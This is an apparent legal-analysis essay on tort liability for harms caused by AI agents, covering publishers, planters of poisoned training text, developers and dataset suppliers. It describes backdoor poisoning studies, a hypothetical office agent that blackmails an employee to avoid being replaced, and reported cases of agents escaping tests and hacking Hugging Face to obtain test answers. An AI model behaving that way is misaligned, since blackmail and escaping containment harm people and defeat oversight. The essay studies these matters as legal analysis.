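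Unlike in *Rice*, Paladin did not concede intent in *Wilson v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, but Magistrate Judge Coffin (2001) still allowed the claims of aiding and abetting and conspiracy to continue. Coffin agreed that a jury could infer intent from the evidence Luttig had listed, and added that Paladin kept selling the book after learning of the book's role in the Horn murders. The order answers the objection that *Rice* depends entirely on an unusual agreement between lawyers.

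Coffin dismissed Wilson's claims for negligence and strict product liability. Those claims attacked the book's contents, so they had to meet the *Brandenburg* test, and the main evidence for them was Paladin's intent, which the other claims already covered. The distinction between carelessness and intent matters a great deal for training text. An author who carelessly publishes something dangerous gets the ordinary protection for speech, but may lose that protection by publishing the same words to help someone commit a crime.

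### Guns for hire

Two suits against *Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine about mercenaries and military affairs, tested whether a publisher could be liable for carelessness alone. Both arose from 1985 contract killings arranged through its classified advertisements.

Robert Black found his wife's killer through an advertisement that offered former Marines for "high risk assignments". A jury awarded Sandra Black's son and mother $9.4 million, and the Fifth Circuit reversed. Judge Davis (1989), in *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc*, used a well-known formula, also from Learned Hand, under which a defendant is careless if

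B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking precautions, P the probability of harm and L the gravity of the injury. As many as nine of the magazine's roughly 2,000 personal-service advertisements had been linked to criminal plots, so P was small but real, and L was very large.

Davis nevertheless found that the burden of precaution, B, outweighed the risk. The advertiser had placed seven bodyguards with an oil conglomerate, and a psychiatrist testifying for the family had given up on identifying criminal advertisements from code words. The magazine could have avoided the risk only by rejecting every ambiguous advertisement, and Davis held that it had no duty to do so.

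The other advertisement began "GUN FOR HIRE" and ended "All jobs considered". Richard Braun's business partner answered it, and one of the men who came to Braun's home near Atlanta shot Braun dead and wounded his 16-year-old son. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc.* (1992), Judge Anderson of the Eleventh Circuit applied the same formula and upheld an award of $4,375,000 against the magazine.

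Anderson attributed the different result to the trial judges' jury instructions. Sandra Black's family could win if a reasonable publisher would have seen that the advertisement "could reasonably be interpreted" as an offer to commit crimes, given the rest of the magazine. Braun's sons could win only if the advertisement on its face presented a "clearly identifiable unreasonable risk" of violent crime. The magazine had no duty to investigate. The two advertisers gave similar testimony, both saying that they had wanted lawful work and that most of their callers wanted crimes.

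*Braun* is the more useful case for holding authors liable, because liability there did not require intent to help a killer. But advertising has weaker constitutional protection than books or journalism, and the public loses little when a magazine drops an ad offering armed men for unspecified jobs. Even so, Tatro's paper *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* criticised the decision for letting negligence law restrict press freedom too much. The magazine was also publishing someone else's words, so its position is closer to a data curator's than to an author's.

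### What counts as helping

The Supreme Court gave the fullest recent account of aiding and abetting in a case about terrorism. After a member of Islamic State killed Nawras Alassaf at an Istanbul nightclub, Alassaf's family sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. In 2023 the justices unanimously ruled for the companies. They defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another’s wrongdoing" (Willamette Law Online, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, 2023).

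The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the family had to connect the companies to a specific wrong, the nightclub attack, and not just to Islamic State in general. The companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else, and their algorithms had matched its posts to users in the same way as all other posts. The justices called this passive assistance. They wanted strong evidence of both real help and a guilty state of mind when a plaintiff complains mainly that a defendant failed to stop someone. They feared that ordinary merchants could otherwise be liable for any misuse of their goods.

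The case interpreted a federal statute, so it does not settle state tort law. But The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Torts 2d and Torts 3d* notes that the justices took their definition from judge-made law, including an influential summary called the Restatement (Second) of Torts, and state judges draw on the same material.

Publishing to unknown readers will usually not meet this definition. Someone who posts an article on the open web normally knows of no particular crime, gives a criminal only what every other reader gets, and does not share the criminal's aim. Paladin did not know about Perry's plan either, and would have had a better argument after *Taamneh* than it had in 1997. But it had sent Perry detailed instructions for the crime he committed, and had conceded that it wanted killers to use them. A publisher that sent such instructions but made no such concession would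 be a much closer case.

### Novelists, researchers and writers of manuals

The ship story's author is not answerable under any of these tests. The author wrote to entertain a magazine's readers, knew of no planned blackmail and advertised nothing. Knowing that developers train models on fiction would make little difference, since Luttig doubted that even knowledge of possible misuse would be enough for liability.

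A thriller containing a working recipe for poison is a harder case. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *American Constitutionalism*, ask students whether the result in *Rice* would change if the instructions were part of a dramatic narrative. It probably would not if the story were a thin disguise. Paladin suggested that *Hit Man* was in effect a comic book whose promotion of murder nobody could take seriously, and the judges did not believe it. A real novel has an obvious purpose besides instruction, even if a criminal could learn a lot from it. *Hit Man* advised its readers to search crime fiction for new methods, but that did not make the novelists accomplices.

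Safety researchers are in a more uncomfortable position, because a researcher who publishes a detailed account of a model blackmailing someone can expect later models to train on it, and may suspect that some will learn to do the same. But the researcher's purpose is to warn people, and Luttig's remarks about news reporting apply equally to research. In a 1997 report on bomb-making information, which Luttig quoted, the U.S. Department of Justice similarly concluded that the government generally may not punish people for distributing truthful information they obtained lawfully, even if using it would be dangerous.

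Coffin's additional ground is the one that should concern a researcher. Suppose a developer shows that its model copied the blackmail from a researcher's paper, and the researcher leaves it online. Paladin's continued sales counted against it because they fitted with much other evidence that it wanted murderers as customers. Without such evidence, leaving the paper up suggests only that the researcher still thinks people should read it. A notice asking developers to exclude the paper from training might be worthwhile, though no case requires one.

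Both toxicologists and terrorists write dangerous instructions for human readers. A textbook on poisons has many lawful readers, and its author would almost certainly win if sued. A person who posts bomb-making directions on an extremist forum, hoping that someone will use them, is in much the same legal position as Paladin. The U.S. Department of Justice thought that Congress could punish people who distribute such directions intending to facilitate crime, and Congress passed such a law in 1999.

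Suppose a model learns the directions from the forum and repeats them to a user, who builds a bomb. This fits the law of aiding and abetting fairly well, because a person committed the crime and the writer wanted strangers to do so. The main difficulty would be proving the link between the writer and the bombing. Perry had bought the book, kept it and followed it closely, but the bomber may never have heard of the forum, and the model may have combined the forum's directions with material from many other places. The writer would also argue that the developer should have trained the model to refuse.

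### Text planted for models

A person who plants text to make models misbehave has a purpose that looks unlawful from the start. It is less obvious that a few documents could have any effect in a corpus of billions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger models more text. They added documents to each corpus that were designed to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue.

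Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed for an attack stayed roughly constant as models and corpora grew. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 250 documents were enough in that study and 100 generally were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text used in the largest training run.

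The backdoor in those experiments only made a model produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complicated as stealing data, and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. The experimenters also put the documents into the corpus themselves. An outsider would need a crawler to collect them and a curator to let them through.

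Two papers from 2026 have started to fill these gaps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* follows planted text from web pages through crawling and filtering to the answers of a trained model. It notes that earlier work had concentrated on a few sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in one modern corpus. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that follow-up work found planted text can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines, and that its effects on chatbots have survived common forms of post-training. It adds that these studies measured only what chatbots write, and examines whether planted text can make an agent act, which is the question that matters for the freight company's employee.

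Planted text could also be easier to connect to an injury than the ship story, which was only one of many like it. If one person wrote all 250 documents, and a model trained without them had no backdoor, that person's conduct would be a factual cause in the ordinary sense. Someone would still have to find the documents, identify the author and pay to train the comparison model.

### When the accomplice's partner is a machine

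Suppose a rival of the developer plants text so that office agents will threaten employees, and the freight company's agent then sends its threat. The rival seems more blameworthy than Paladin, which did not choose to have any particular person killed and had some harmless readers among its buyers. But the rule in *Rice* fits the rival badly, because an accomplice is liable for helping with someone else's wrong. The justices in *Taamneh* spoke of aiding "another person", and an AI agent is not a person in law and cannot commit a tort.

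Coffin described a limit that creates the same problem. The man who sold drug-making instructions by post had also sold them to an undercover officer, but he could not be liable for aiding the officer, because aiding requires a wrongdoer and the officer committed no crime. The developer is a legal person, but it was careless at most, and the rival did not consciously join in its carelessness. The rule would apply normally only if a human user knew about the backdoor and triggered it to commit a crime.

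It would be perverse for the rival to escape liability because no other person stood between the plan and the victim. It is better to treat the rival as the person who sent the threat. Criminal law already does something similar when an adult uses a small child or an unwitting messenger to commit a crime. Tort law doesn't require a wrongdoer to be present either. In 1971 Iowa's highest court upheld damages against a couple who rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone opening a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. Planted text is more like that shotgun than like *Hit Man*, because it is meant to work without anyone else deciding to do wrong.

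On this approach, the employee could sue the rival for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the rival, unlike the developer, meant to cause distress. The rival need not have known which employee would receive a threat, just as the couple did not know who would open the door. If the planted text instead made an agent give customers false payment details, the customers could sue for fraud, since they would have relied on a lie that the planter arranged. These claims require proof of what the planter wanted the model to do, and a general hope that it would malfunction might not be enough.

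A free speech defence looks weak for text that nobody was supposed to read and that its author wrote to cause a particular injury. The defence gets stronger as the author's purpose gets milder. A pacifist might publish an essay urging future models to refuse military work, and a novelist might fill a website with nonsense to spoil models trained on it without permission. Both want models to behave in ways developers do not want, but neither wants anyone hurt. The essay is also ordinary advocacy that people can read and argue with. If courts treated every attempt to influence a model as an attempt to cause harm, they would endanger a good deal of writing about AI.

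The novelist's nonsense might still raise a question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on computer crime. One provision covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of information and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. The Act defines damage to include impairing the integrity of a program or system, which a backdoor arguably does. But the novelist did not break into a computer or send the developer anything, since the developer's own crawler collected the text. No court appears to have decided whether planting text for a crawler counts as causing its transmission.

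Even a broad reading of the Act would mostly help developers. It lets some victims sue, but the losses it recognises are mainly the costs of investigating and repairing computer systems and of interruptions to service. The tort of trespass to chattels, which protects movable property from interference, has a similar limitation. California's highest court held in 2003 that a former Intel employee's unwanted emails to its staff were not a trespass, because they neither damaged the company's computers nor impaired how they worked. A developer whose model someone had sabotaged could show such harm more easily than Intel could, though it would have to explain why it collected the text. The threatened employee would do better to sue the rival for the threat, and perhaps the developer if it had ignored a known risk of planted text.

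## The view that the developer answers for what it trained on

The developer decided to train on the texts in its corpus, whoever wrote them. It picked the sources and decided how heavily to weight each one, for instance by showing the model an encyclopedia several times and a message board only once. It also decided what later training to add to counter habits it did not want. On the view that developers should answer for this kind of harm, these choices are the developer's own conduct, whatever the ship story's author meant by the story.

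The developer may even have produced some of the text itself. Ramakrishnan points out that fresh text on the internet may be running out, and that developers increasingly train on synthetic data, some of it written by models. The developer is close to being the original author of that data.

Legal scholars who would hold developers responsible disagree about how careful a developer has to be, and about whether carelessness should matter at all.

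### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Most scholars of AI liability have wanted courts to replace negligence with something stricter or more specialised. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, mainly because it covers nearly everything a developer does. Strict product liability generally applies only to things a business sells or distributes, so it would not cover a developer that uses a dangerous model internally or lets thieves copy the weights. Ramakrishnan mentions a model that OpenAI had not sold to anyone, which escaped from a contained test in 2026 and hacked another company's database.

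He also worries that strict liability could lead a developer to hold back a model that does far more good than harm, because the developer would have to pay for all of the harm but would collect only part of the benefit. In a negligence case, a court can count the benefits to everyone when it decides whether the developer took a reasonable risk.

Ramakrishnan also objects to product liability's use of the word "design". In pretraining, an automated search finds the model's weights, so the developer discovers them more than it designs them. Under California's standard jury instruction on design defects, jurors consider the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative design, which he thinks would confuse them if the real complaint was that the developer had tested too little. Under the negligence instruction, they only decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

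The choice of training text is more like design than the weights are, because people make it deliberately. Ramakrishnan quotes Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who favours product liability, saying a plaintiff could cite choices such as how a developer cleaned its training data. He accepts this but thinks a jury looking at a finished product will tend to misjudge the importance of such choices.

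Ramakrishnan limits the duty he proposes to conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort in a human. A general duty not to cause severe distress would let people sue when a company retired a chatbot they had grown attached to. A general duty not to help others commit fraud would expose a programming teacher to liability if a pupil later cheated people online. Blackmail falls well within the narrower duty. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models already requires large developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, including a model that commits what would be extortion if a human did it. That law makes extortion by a model hard to dismiss as fanciful, though it would not decide the case, because one employee's ordeal is not a catastrophe.

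One of Ramakrishnan's arguments for recognising this duty is that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, so they should not now be able to deny the responsibility. He concedes that this stretches the usual doctrine, because victims could rarely show that they had relied on the promise.

A better argument is that the developer made both the agent and its disposition to do wrong. In 2023 New York's highest court let an outsider sue an investment bank over an employee's fraud, on the ground that the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit it. The bank had only hired the wrongdoer, so a developer's connection with the agent it made is closer. Announcing that the agent learned blackmail from fiction does not weaken that connection, because the announcement, if true, describes how the developer came to build an agent that blackmails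 people.

For Ramakrishnan, a developer's liability depends on whether it acted reasonably in releasing a model that might behave dangerously. He rejects vicarious liability, which would treat the agent as an employee and make the developer pay for whatever the agent did wrong, partly because a model can behave sensibly while its developer is careless. In his example, a model identifies a poisonous mushroom as safe to eat because a database supplied by the developer lists it as safe. He argues that it would be absurd to excuse the developer because the model's reliance on the database was reasonable.

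Under his malfunction doctrine, the agent's threat is still evidence of carelessness, though a jury would not have to find for the employee. He also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Either version would help a plaintiff who cannot find an expert witness, since many of the people who understand these systems work for the leading developers, used to, or depend on them for access. The employee also would not have to show which texts, or which stage of training, was at fault.

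Under the doctrine, a jury may reasonably infer carelessness from an accident that careful people usually avoid. But if even careful developers cannot reliably keep their agents from making threats, one threat is weak evidence that a particular developer was careless.

Ramakrishnan does not think tort law is enough on its own. Society depends on developers to find out what their models might do, and liability gives them a reason not to look. A developer that tests its agent for blackmail and publishes the results helps future plaintiffs prove that the harm was foreseeable. Research that traces bad conduct to training text also helps plaintiffs, by showing that the problem lay in something the developer chose.

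Very large harms create another difficulty, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A developer facing a ruinous judgment might even take bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive it. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add extra damages when a developer failed to discover and disclose a harm, or never hired independent experts to look for it, but doubts this would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, with outsiders checking their work. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that stricter regulation might be premature, but he now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

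### Objective standards and professional custom

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) note that many legal rules depend on what someone intended, but argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do. Under a rule that requires intent, everyone involved might therefore escape liability. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts either treat a program as if it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the people who design and use it to an objective standard such as reasonable care. In their view, nobody should be able to get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with a machine.

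Ayres and Balkin's reasoning helps explain why the law might protect a careless author but not a careless developer. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required proof of a guilty state of mind because people who fear being punished for an honest mistake may keep quiet. They argue that this concern does not apply to a program, which has no political liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. But a developer worried about lawsuits could train its model to refuse a great deal of harmless conversation. Their article answers this objection only in part, by arguing that the public's interest in hearing speech does not normally change the standard of liability.

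Their account makes the most direct claim of the three about training text. They discuss models that invent crimes and attribute them to real people, and argue that designers owe a duty of "reasonable care in choosing materials for pretraining and fine-tuning". (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.) They say designers must also filter out harmful material, test for risks, keep updating their systems and warn users, and that a warning does not excuse a careless design. The argument seems to apply to blackmail too, since a threat is at least as serious as a false statement.

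Ramakrishnan disagrees with Ayres and Balkin about intentions. He thinks an agent that pursues ends in service of its goals has intentions in the legally relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. This makes little difference to the employee's case, because either way a court could treat the threat as deliberate and then examine what the developer did. They differ more over the standard of care. Ayres and Balkin would apply whatever standard a human in the same role would face, which could be strict liability or the very high duty of loyalty and care that a trustee owes. Ramakrishnan relies on a standard of reasonable care, and accepts that lesser duties might suit some of the other companies involved.

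In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) asks whether the people who build AI models should be judged by the same kind of standard as doctors and lawyers. In a malpractice case, the jury decides only whether the professional departed from customary practice in the field, not what would have been reasonable. Choi thinks this standard suits occupations that depend on subjective judgement, carry a high risk of bad outcomes and provide something society needs. He finds that developers exercise most of their discretion in the preparatory stages of building a model, including some data curation. Training text is therefore one of the areas where the field's customs might eventually matter most.

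But in 2024 Choi did not think society depended on AI as it depends on medicine or ordinary software, so he recommended strict liability for the time being. As AI became part of ordinary life, courts could move to the malpractice standard where experts disagree and to ordinary reasonable care where they agree. AI's move into ordinary life may already be under way, as Ramakrishnan lists programming, scientific research and customer service among the work that models have started to do.

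Suppose no developer trained agents against blackmail when the freight company bought its agent. Under strict liability, the developer would still have to pay if a defect in the agent caused the harm. Under the malpractice standard, it would probably win, because it did what other developers did. Under ordinary negligence, the industry's custom would be evidence in its favour but would not decide the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few others in the trade supplied radios either, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

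The ordinary standard seems the best of the three for now. Practices in AI change within months, and if courts relied on industry practice, a handful of companies would in effect set the standard they were judged by.

### What a careful developer would have done

To prove breach, the employee would normally point to a precaution that the developer failed to take. Hand's formula, which the judges used in the *Soldier of Fortune* cases, can be adapted to a single precaution. Skipping it is careless if

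B < (N₀ − N₁) × L,

where B is its yearly cost, N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of threats to expect in a year without it and with it, and L is the average loss from a threat.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's agents work in 50,000 offices and that an agent threatens somebody in one of every 10,000 offices each year, for a total of five threats. If each causes a loss of $200,000, a precaution that prevents four of them saves $800,000 a year, and a developer that refused to spend $300,000 on it was careless. If the precaution cost $5 million, the developer could reasonably skip it, unless it also prevented other foreseeable harm, such as fraud or the deletion of files. Juries have to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent in the same way, though they rarely have such exact figures. The employee must also show that the missing precaution would probably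 have stopped this particular threat.

The developer could have used software to find and remove stories about hostile machines from the corpus. Since developers already filter out spam and duplicates, another filter need not be very expensive to run. The bigger drawback is that a broad filter would remove novels, film reviews, news reports and much of the research on AI safety, and a model that had never read about such behaviour might be worse at recognising it. The benefit is also uncertain, because the corpus would still contain many accounts of people blackmailing others. A developer that decided to filter only after training would also have to pay for a new training run.

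Adding text avoids most of these problems. A developer can write, or have a model write, stories in which an AI system accepts being replaced, without removing any literature. But Kutasov and colleagues did not report success with such stories until 2026, and a developer is not careless for failing to use a method before anyone had good reason to think it worked. American courts also generally don't let a plaintiff use a company's later fix as proof that it was careless before, since this would discourage companies from fixing things.

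The employee has a stronger argument about post-training. An office agent reads files and sends email, so safety training consisting only of chat conversations would leave out most of what it does. The developer could have seen this gap without a theory about science fiction. To fill it, the developer would have to build simulated offices, put the agent in situations where good conduct conflicts with its task, and train it to respond properly. That costs money, and an agent trained too cautiously may refuse to send a legitimate warning or demand for payment. But a developer that already uses simulated tasks to make its agent competent could use similar tasks to teach it good conduct.

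Testing before release looks even easier to justify. After Anthropic published its blackmail scenarios in 2025, any developer could have run similar ones. A few thousand simulated conversations cost very little compared with training a leading model, and the main drawback is probably delay. But a test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result. If the agent had threatened people in the simulation, the developer would have had to retrain it, restrict what it could do or postpone the sale.

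A developer that keeps control of its model can also monitor it after release. Ramakrishnan describes systems in which software flags suspicious activity and employees review it. A second model could have held back any outgoing email that looked like a threat, but this would have required more computing, caused some false alarms and reduced the freight company's privacy.

The employee's weakest claim is therefore that the developer should have left the ship story out of the training data. A much stronger claim is that a company selling an office agent should have checked what the agent would do when somebody tried to replace it. If developers are responsible for what they trained on, it will usually be because they failed to correct for its effects.

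### The developer's replies

Nobody can read the whole corpus, and courts have accepted similar defenses from publishers, as when the Ninth Circuit declined to make Putnam check a whole mushroom encyclopedia. But Putnam was selling a book for people to read and judge, whereas the developer turned the text into an agent that acts. The developer can also search the corpus with software, take samples and test the finished model. Testing would reveal a tendency to blackmail even if nobody found its source.

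Some developers also treat their selection of text as valuable. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to reveal their training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called its datasets and the way it uses them trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". A company that claims a competitive advantage from its choice of text will find it harder to argue that the contents were beyond its control, although it can choose its sources carefully and still not know what is on every page.

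Another reply is that nobody knew, when the developer trained the model, that stories could have this effect. This may be a good defence of including the stories, but it is a poor defence of later selling the agent if other developers had by then published tests showing blackmail. Ayres and Balkin's duty to keep updating a system would continue even after the sale. A developer that still controls its model can retrain or withdraw it when new evidence appears, but one that has published the weights cannot. Publishing them may therefore remain blameless if it was reasonable at the time, even if the model later turns out to be dangerous.

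The developer could also point to the freight company, which chose what the agent could read and send. Those choices mattered, but they do not excuse the developer if it sold the agent for exactly this kind of work. Ayres and Balkin expect several companies to contribute to one system, each with a duty that depends on its part. The developer's defense would be much stronger if the freight company had removed a safeguard. Ramakrishnan thinks it is far from clear that a developer should pay when someone else has removed the protections from a model whose weights the developer published, because such claims might make publishing weights too expensive.

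### What plaintiffs have alleged so far

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the broadest official attempt to blame a developer for its agents' conduct. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that there were about 700 agents. They reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

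The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable and capable of destructive acts, deliberately left out or removed their safeguards during training and experiments, and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

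The earlier escapes, if the state can prove them, are its best evidence of foreseeability, because they would have warned OpenAI about these agents in this environment. The complaint also cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. Those are less persuasive, since a company can worry about a danger in general without knowing that a particular test is unsafe. The total of 80 incidents proves little until the dates are known, because only those before the attack could have warned OpenAI.

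Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares, rather than on negligence. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, a penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the competition law, the return of money wrongly obtained and the surrender of profits. A win for California would therefore not establish that a developer owes damages to someone in the employee's position, though a court's findings about what OpenAI should have expected could influence later cases.

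OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and said it was adding monitoring and isolating its tests more thoroughly. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the suit by saying California is targeting a problem faced by "every major AI lab". That could be close to a defence under a malpractice standard. Under ordinary negligence, it has the same weakness as the tug owners' argument, and it also suggests that OpenAI had every reason to know about the problem.

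Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wall Street Journal). The complaint's introduction dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and blames OpenAI's decisions about testing and oversight. It does not mention the text the models learned from.

Suits over chatbots follow a similar pattern. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports that seven suits filed in California in November 2025 claim OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, too early and despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and flattered its users. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled the safety team and cut months of safety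 testing to one week because of competition. If true, this would be strong evidence of breach, because it would show that OpenAI had a precaution available and cut it short to save time.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state therefore does not have to rely on a single standard of care. The Florida Attorney General says that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of safety and disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. The state also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

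At least one lawsuit has raised the choice of training data. The complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, alleged, among many other faults, that the company had trained its chatbot on data known for toxic and sexually explicit conversations. No plaintiff appears to have argued that a developer should have kept stories about hostile machines out of its training data. Plaintiffs have practical reasons to focus on testing and release instead. Internal warnings and shortened schedules leave records that a jury can easily understand, whereas a claim about the training data would require the plaintiff to get access to it and prove what a model trained on different text would have done.

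## The view that dataset suppliers share the responsibility

Developers train on a great deal of data that other people collected, and on this view the collectors should sometimes pay for the resulting harm. In *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability*, published in The Regulatory Review, James Andrews, a professor of business administration, cites credit reporting as a precedent. In 1970 Congress made American credit bureaus responsible for the accuracy of their files. Many errors came from the businesses that supplied the information, so in 1996 Congress required those suppliers to investigate disputes and pass on corrections.

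Andrews concludes that responsibility should rest with whoever can verify the data. A licensed news archive can check its own records. Scraped web text has no accountable source, so responsibility for it falls on the institution that aggregates it, whether a data curator or the developer. His main example is a chatbot that invented criminal accusations, which could be checked against the facts. The ship story is fiction, so nobody can verify it, and a curator's responsibility for it has to depend on what the curator knew about its likely effects and could have done about them.

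### Who supplies the data

A web archive such as Common Crawl saves pages from the public web and lets anyone download them. Its operators choose what to collect, but they know little about the content of any one page or which of the archive's many users will train a model on it.

The maker of a filtered public dataset chooses what to keep from an archive like this. It knows its filtering rules and the scores its software gave each item. It can publish a corrected version but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. A host, such as Hugging Face, stores datasets that others upload. It can scan them and take them down, but often learns of a problem only when a user reports it.

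A paid data vendor usually knows its customer and often knows what the data is for. If a developer orders 5,000 sample conversations for an office agent, the vendor may commission every word and can make promises about the result in the contract. The developer's own data team knows more than any outside supplier, including how customers will use the agent and what later training the developer plans. But the team's work is legally the developer's, so the employee would gain nothing by treating the team as a separate supplier.

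### Bookseller or parts maker

A curator would like courts to treat it as a distributor of books. When the Ninth Circuit held that the mushroom guide's publisher had no duty to check the text, it cited a Florida decision from the 1970s that protected a bookseller. The Florida court had held that the sales warranty did not cover the ideas in a book that the seller merely passed on without inspecting. The comparison fits a web archive, which handles pages in bulk for every kind of user, and it fits a host that has received no complaints.

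The comparison suits a filtered dataset less well, because filtering is a kind of inspection in which the curator runs software over every item and discards some. The curator also supplies text mainly to machines rather than to human readers.

The other comparison is with a supplier of parts or raw materials. McArthur Davis worked at Sharp's microwave oven factory in Memphis, on a line of six presses made by Komatsu. Each press had a light curtain, a safety device that stopped the line if anything broke its beam. Another company had designed the line to Sharp's specifications, with a robot in the path of one beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. In 1996 Davis reached into a press to remove a scrap of metal, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand.

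In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), a federal appeals court asked the Supreme Court of Tennessee what state law required of a parts supplier. The court adopted section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under that section, a commercial supplier is liable if its component was defective and the defect caused the harm. A supplier of a sound component is liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. Courts apply the same principle to raw materials.

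Without the rule, a supplier would need experts in every customer's business to second-guess the customer's designs. According to the Restatement's comments, helping to decide which component best serves the product can count as a substantial part. Making a component to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough on its own.

An archive takes no part in designing anyone's model, and a vendor that writes conversations to a developer's order is probably safe from liability too. But a vendor has arguably helped to design an office agent if its staff help decide which situations the agent should practise and leave out any in which somebody tries to replace it. The parts rule separates suppliers more sensibly than the bookseller rule does, because it depends on what each supplier contributed to the model. However, it belongs to product liability, so it applies only if courts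 treat datasets and models as products.

### When data is defective

Fischer (2002), a law professor, notes that an earlier Restatement would apparently make a supplier of raw coffee beans liable if arsenic had contaminated them, although suppliers of raw materials are seldom liable. Arsenic makes the beans dangerous to everyone who drinks the coffee, whereas any harm from the ship story depends on how a developer uses it. A developer making a tool for novelists would want the story, and one making a filter for threatening emails might need it. Its effect on an office agent depends on an enormous number of other texts and on the developer's later training. The same is true of nearly all ordinary text, so a court would struggle to call such text defective.

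Planted text is much closer to arsenic, because hardly any customer would want a dataset containing backdoor documents like those that Souly and colleagues tested. But strict liability would make a curator pay even if it had no way to spot them. That seems harsh for a small non-profit and easier to defend for a vendor that charges for quality.

If a vendor sells data as screened for planted text but never screened it, the developer can sue for breach of contract. The employee could argue that the vendor voluntarily took on a duty to check, as *Good Housekeeping* did when it gave products its seal. That argument is weaker here because the employee never saw the vendor's promise, whereas shoppers saw the seal.

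Material that is illegal to possess is the clearest defect, because ordinary customers have no lawful use for it.

### The LAION-5B images

LAION-5B was a public dataset for training image generators, including Stable Diffusion. It held more than 5.85 billion entries from Common Crawl, with links to images rather than the images themselves, according to LAION (2023), the non-profit that made it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images, and he described the search methods in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

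Thiel started with links that LAION's own software had marked as unsafe. He ran them through PhotoDNA, a service that matches images to known abuse images by their digital fingerprints, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. Fortune (2023) reported that researchers had previously thought image generators produced child abuse images only by combining adult pornography with innocent photographs of children. Thiel found that the illegal images in the dataset probably had some influence on the models, but he did not show that the influence was large. Even an obvious defect in a dataset may therefore not be the cause of a particular harmful output.

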